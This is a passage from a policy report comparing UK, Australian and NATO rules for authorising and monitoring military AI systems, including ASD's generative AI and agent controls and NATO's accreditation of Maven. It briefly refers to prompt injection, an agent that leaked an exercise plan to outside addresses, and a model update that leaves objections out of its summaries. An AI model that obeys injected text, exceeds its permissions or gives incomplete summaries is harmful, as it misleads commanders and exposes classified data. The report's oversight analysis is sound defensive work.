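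Each major MOD organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When an AI system moves from development into service, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. The organisations' executive boards also send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

Under the British rule, if a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. An American authorising official may revoke an authorisation in the same situation but does not have to. The British rule works only if the team has defined the bounds beforehand, for example by deciding how many wrong summaries from an assistant are too many.

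The published directive contains no general duty to report AI incidents to a central office. It refers to internal policy on reporting ethical concerns, but MOD removed the details from the public version, so that policy may contain a stricter duty. If MOD relies on a yearly statement, it will be slow to learn that several headquarters have the same faulty model.

### Authorisation in Australia

Australia's process is much closer to the American one. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, sets out the rules in its Information Security Manual, which it now updates every three months. The latest edition is from September 2026. The manual is advice unless a law or lawful direction makes it compulsory.

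The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) sets out six steps based on NIST's framework, ending with authorisation and monitoring. The authorising officer is the organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate for systems up to SECRET, and the head of ASD or a delegate for TOP SECRET systems. If a company provides the service, the customer's own chief information security officer still decides whether to authorise it.

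DoD, by contrast, prefers authorising officials from the leadership of the organisation that needs the system. An Australian security chief has less reason to want the staff assistant and may find it easier to refuse, but is also further from the colonels who read its summaries. Assessment is less independent, since organisations may use their own assessors for anything below TOP SECRET, though they can also hire assessors from an ASD register.

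The authorisation package includes a plan for managing changes and another for continuous monitoring, along with the usual security plan, assessment report and list of repairs. Before the authorising officer signs, the system owner therefore has to work out who will notice a new model version. The officer can grant an ongoing authorisation, limit the system's functions, set an expiry date or refuse.

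ASD lists events that may call for more risk management, including new threats, a major incident, major changes to the architecture and the discovery that a control is less effective than planned. A new model version is not on the list. One system owner could reasonably treat it as a major change, while another could treat it as routine maintenance.

### Australia's controls for generative AI

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has added AI controls quickly. Its *September 2025 changes* (2025) extended a control on detecting hostile prompts, which had covered language models, to all generative AI, and added one on storing models in files that cannot run code. The table shows later changes.

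| Edition | Examples of new AI controls |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Verify the source and integrity of models; filter outputs for sensitive data |
| March 2026 | Do not train models on an organisation's data without the data owner's consent |
| June 2026 | Cut AI that handles classified data off from direct access to public sources; set a baseline of expected behaviour |
| September 2026 | Give each agent its own identity; limit its tools; log what it does |

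The agent controls in the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) closely match the mail agent's problems. Under them, the agent would need an identity separate from the major's and an entry in a register of agents that lists its owner, purpose, accounts, tools and data. It could open a file only if both the major and the agent's current task allowed it. DoD has published similar advice for software teams, but its Tailoring Guide has no such controls specifically for agents.

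Sending a file outside the system would need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) suggests showing the approver the proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the likely consequences. A major who saw a stranger's address beside the exercise plan would have a fair chance of stopping the leak, but would be less likely to notice it after dozens of requests in a day.

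The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) warns that cleaning and marking outside text cannot eliminate prompt injection. Yet one of the new controls calls for owners to prevent that text from overriding system instructions. The host can guarantee this for an agent's permissions but not for what the model writes.

ASD recommends vulnerability assessments and penetration tests before deployment, before significant changes and at least every six months. Until September, the minimum frequency was once a year. The June baseline covers performance as well as behaviour, so it could include the rate of wrong summaries. ASD leaves the owner to set the figures.

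Owners should investigate anomalies in a model's performance, but none of these AI controls requires them to tell anyone outside the organisation. The controls would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach either, because its agent was not running on a government system. Another control could destroy evidence of a mistake, because ASD wants a chat session's prompts and outputs securely deleted when someone removes the session. That protects sensitive data, but a colonel who clears a chat may also erase the false summary that an investigator needs. For agents, ASD also wants outputs logged centrally, and the owner would have to reconcile this with the deletion requirement.

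### The Australian Defence policy

Australia's Department of Defence released its own AI policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in March 2026. It covers all AI, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), but has no specific rules for chatbots or other generative tools. According to the law firm Mallesons, government-wide guidance allows staff to use public generative AI tools with information marked OFFICIAL, but not OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. Defence does not appear to have published its own version of this guidance.

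The policy makes one named official, the Accountable Officer, answerable for an AI capability at each stage of its life. The post passes to someone else when, for example, the capability moves from purchase into service. Before the handover, the outgoing officer must document the capability's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. The outgoing officer remains accountable for earlier decisions.

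Accountable Officers must also monitor and report on how their teams detect and correct unintended bias and harm. Defence requires testing and reviews after incidents, but does not name an office to collect reports of a model's mistakes. It also does not explain how the Accountable Officer and the authorising officer under ASD's manual should work together, or what happens if they disagree.

### NATO's accreditation of Maven

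NATO's security accreditation serves much the same purpose as an ATO. Its Security Accreditation Board decides whether a shared system may run on NATO's classified network. NATO does not appear to have published the board's detailed rules, or any rules on authorising generative AI. The best public evidence of its approach is therefore a recent purchase.

NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system brings military data together for commanders and includes applications built on large language models. DefenseScoop reported that the purchase took only six months from the first statement of requirements.

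Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO's operational command expected to start using Maven within 30 days. Full accreditation came more than a year later, in June 2026. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) quotes the colonel in charge as saying that this gave "full authorization to operate" for exercises, missions and other activities. The word "full" suggests that a narrower approval covered the first year, but NATO has not described it.

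The board accredited a platform that can run any AI model. Its current models include some from France's Mistral and America's Meta, and NATO plans to add more. DoD would put each new model through Assess Only. NATO may have a similar step, but it has not said whether a new model has to go back to the board.

NATO tested Maven in several exercises, including one in which it automated the scripting and the responses of the opposing force. Exercises are good for finding out whether staff can use a system under pressure, but they test prompt injection poorly unless somebody plays an attacker who plants instructions. NATO has published no attack results or error rates, and it does not appear to have published any rule on reporting a model's misbehaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, but NATO did not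 mention the standard when it announced Maven's accreditation.

### The four systems compared

| System | Who accepts the risk | What they approve | How they test models | What happens when a model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An authorising official | The host system, with the model as a component | Assess Only, in as much depth as each organisation chooses | Staff report cyber incidents; false answers have no general channel |
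| United Kingdom | The project for cyber risk; higher approvers as AI risk rises | Each use of AI | Against the project's own targets, and again after updates | Users withdraw the system until someone reviews it; no public duty to report centrally |
| Australia | The security chief, plus an Accountable Officer in Defence | The system | Security tests every six months and a baseline of expected behaviour | Owners investigate; no AI control requires an outside report |
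| NATO | The Security Accreditation Board | The platform on its network | In exercises; no published results for models | No published rule |

### A signature or a continuing owner

The case for having an official authorise a system at a fixed point is that somebody outside the project can refuse it. The team must gather its evidence by a set date, and an AI assistant is much easier to reject before 300 people depend on it. An owner who carries the risk throughout has an interest in keeping the system running. If staff like the assistant and its error rate gradually rises, the owner can quietly decide that the new rate is acceptable. In Britain, an independent assessor might never examine the change.

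The argument for a continuing owner is that most changes to a model's risk happen after the authorisation is signed. Suppose the supplier replaces the model in March and the new version starts leaving objections out of its summaries. The official who signed in January may be responsible for dozens of other systems and will hear about the problem only if somebody reports it. The owner reads a sample of summaries every month, can switch the assistant off the same day, and under the British and Australian rules must formally pass the risk to a successor.

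Making the continuing owner responsible for the risk suits changing models better, because the owner has nearly all the information about the model's answers. An American authorising official also stays accountable after signing, but depends on the owner for that information. This is a judgement from how the rules work, because none of the four has published incident or error figures that would allow a direct comparison.

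The British approach goes too far in dropping formal sign-off for new projects, because a few decisions need approval from someone outside the project who can refuse it. These are the first deployment, any new permission, such as sending email, and any loosening of the agreed error limit. The owner could approve routine model updates as long as the results stay within that limit. Australian Defence comes closest to this arrangement because it already has both an owner and an outside approver, but it would still have to decide which changes the Accountable Officer may approve alone.
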